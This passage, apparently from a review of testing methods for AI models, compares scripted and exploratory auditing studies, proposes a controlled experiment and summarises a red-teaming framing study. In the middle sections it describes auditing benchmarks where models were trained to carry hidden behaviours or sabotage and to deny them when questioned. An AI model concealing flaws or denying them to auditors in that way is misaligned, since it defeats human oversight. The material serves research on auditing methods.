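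In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) improved the tool so that users could ask for particular kinds of test, such as sentences about friendship. Six people from a technology company each used it for half an hour and found about 0.8 failures per minute. Three tested GPT-3 as a question-answering service, and three tested a model that labels text as positive, negative or neutral.

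The study had no control group, so it can't show what the tool contributed. The users divided their findings into 27 topics of their own, and only two overlapped. This again supports adding different people, although some of the variety comes from having two models to test.

The users of the labelling model started with 13 ready-made topics, and each picked a topic and worked within it instead of exploring openly. The users who tested GPT-3 took ideas from wherever they happened to find them. One noticed a child's mathematics textbook nearby and started asking simple sums. As with Petri's transcripts, a list made in advance can replace a tester's own search as well as guide it, so CheckList's success doesn't mean every list will help.

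Users could also mark an answer as "Not sure". They did so for 13 per cent of the tests they saved from GPT-3, but only 3 per cent of those from the labelling model. Free-form answers are harder to call right or wrong, which supports the expectation that false reports will be harder to define for chat models. In one user's session, GPT-3 named Radiohead when asked which band is best. The paper lists this among the failures because it may reflect a preference for Western culture, though another tester might have accepted the answer.

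People who build applications around newer models have mostly adopted the habits of software testing rather than these tools. In Magalhaes and colleagues' study, one student linked scripted tests to a table of requirements. Another described changing a prompt repeatedly until the answers were "consistent and correct". This process repairs the prompt as well as testing it, and unless somebody records the earlier answers, nobody will know how often the first version failed.

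### Beside the jEdit experiments

| Study | Who tested | What the researchers planted | Time allowed | What counted as found | Did false reports count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jEdit experiments | 200 students and practitioners in all | In 2007, 49 defects, beside the program's own | 90 minutes, or no limit in the replication | A distinct defect that researchers confirmed | Yes |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | 18 people with language-processing experience | Nothing | 2 hours | A test whose failures the tester rated 3 or more out of 5 | No |
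| Ribeiro and Lundberg, experts | 10 people | Nothing | 8 minutes per task | A valid failing test unlike the others | Removed before counting |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 6 practitioners | Nothing | 30 minutes | A test that the user marked as failed | No |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | An AI agent, 16 runs per model and tool | One behaviour in each of 56 models | 25,000 tokens | One right answer in ten guesses | No |
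| Taylor and colleagues | A team of 3 or 4 | Hidden abilities in some of five models | 160 person-hours, then 80 | A correct verdict on each model | Yes |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One person with an automated auditor | Sabotage in three of five models | 2 hours | A correct verdict on each model | Yes |

Some studies of AI models compared groups of people, but without planting any flaws. The studies that did plant flaws involved hardly any people. None of these studies measured whether scripted testers of a model file more false reports than exploratory testers, and none gave the two groups the same total hours. The finding about the time spent writing tests therefore still rests on studies of ordinary programs.

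### Are planted flaws and AI testers good substitutes?

Planted flaws can be easier to find than natural ones because planting them leaves traces. In AuditBench, the tool that continues raw text succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but it helped far less with models that had learned from conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own flaw may reproduce something like them when it continues a text, and few natural flaws are described in training documents this way. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such narrow training may make their models easier to audit.

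Other features make planted flaws harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to deny everything, whereas a chatbot that gets tax rates wrong usually isn't hiding it. Some planted behaviours are also odd, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects. Because planted flaws can be either easier or harder to find than natural ones, nobody can correct a success rate by adding or subtracting a few points. Comparisons between methods are safer, provided the methods are tested on several kinds of planted flaw. Even then, the test should include some natural flaws, because using only planted ones might underestimate exploratory testing, as the 2007 jEdit results suggested.

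An AI agent is also a doubtful substitute for a human explorer. Anthropic found that its agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways that a person wouldn't. AuditBench's investigator didn't use the raw-text tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it, though a person might have tried it out of curiosity. Sixteen runs of one agent also share the same knowledge, so they are weak evidence of what sixteen people would find. But companies already use such agents to test models, and for those companies the results are direct evidence about a tester they might use, including any mistakes that a person wouldn't make.

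### The missing experiment

A better experiment would assign people to approaches at random and give everyone the same total hours. Suppose 300 people each have eight hours to test the payroll assistant. One group writes prompts and scoring criteria, then runs them unchanged. A second group explores. A third plans its tests in one-line notes and doesn't change them, which helps separate the effect of time spent on detailed writing from the benefit of adapting to results. All three groups would need the same prompt-writing software, or none.

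The researchers would plant perhaps ten flaws. Some would appear every time, others in one conversation out of 50, and a few only after several turns. The assistant's natural flaws would remain. Some people in each group would unknowingly receive a copy with no planted flaws, to show how often testers using each approach report a planted flaw that isn't there.

Each tester would submit a conversation in which the assistant failed and a description of when it fails. The researchers would repeat the conversation 50 times and give the description to someone else, who would write new prompts from it. If the assistant failed on those prompts too, the tester would have found a general weakness rather than one unlucky answer. Two reports that predicted the same failures would count as one. The judges wouldn't know which group had sent each report.

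This experiment would be expensive. If testers vary as much as they did in the 2007 jEdit experiment, each group needs about 100 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one flaw per person. If each person reports seven failures, repeating them produces 105,000 answers. Reading those at two minutes each would take 3,500 hours, compared with 2,400 hours for the testing itself. A model would therefore have to grade most of the answers, and people would check a sample. A second round after a repair would add to the cost, but it would measure the advantage scripts have in being easy to run again.

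Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, carried out part of this with an AI attacker in place of people. They rewrote the instructions from five real red teaming exercises to name a target broadly, more narrowly or very exactly, and kept everything else the same, including the attacker. In more than 20,000 attacks on five models, 18.3 per cent succeeded with the broad instructions, 16.1 per cent with the intermediate ones and 17.3 per cent with the exact ones.

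The differences were small and depended on the kind of harm. For two of the three kinds, success fell steadily as the instructions became more exact. For the third, psychological harm, the exact instructions worked best. A manager therefore shouldn't expect one level of freedom to suit every charter.

The attacker revised its prompts in response to the model's answers under every set of instructions, so all the conditions were exploratory in that respect and none used a fixed script. The researchers also counted successful attacks rather than distinct weaknesses, so a hundred successful versions of one trick would score higher than ten attacks that each exposed a different weakness. Feffer and colleagues write that simulations can't replace research with human participants, and that they hope theirs will encourage such research.
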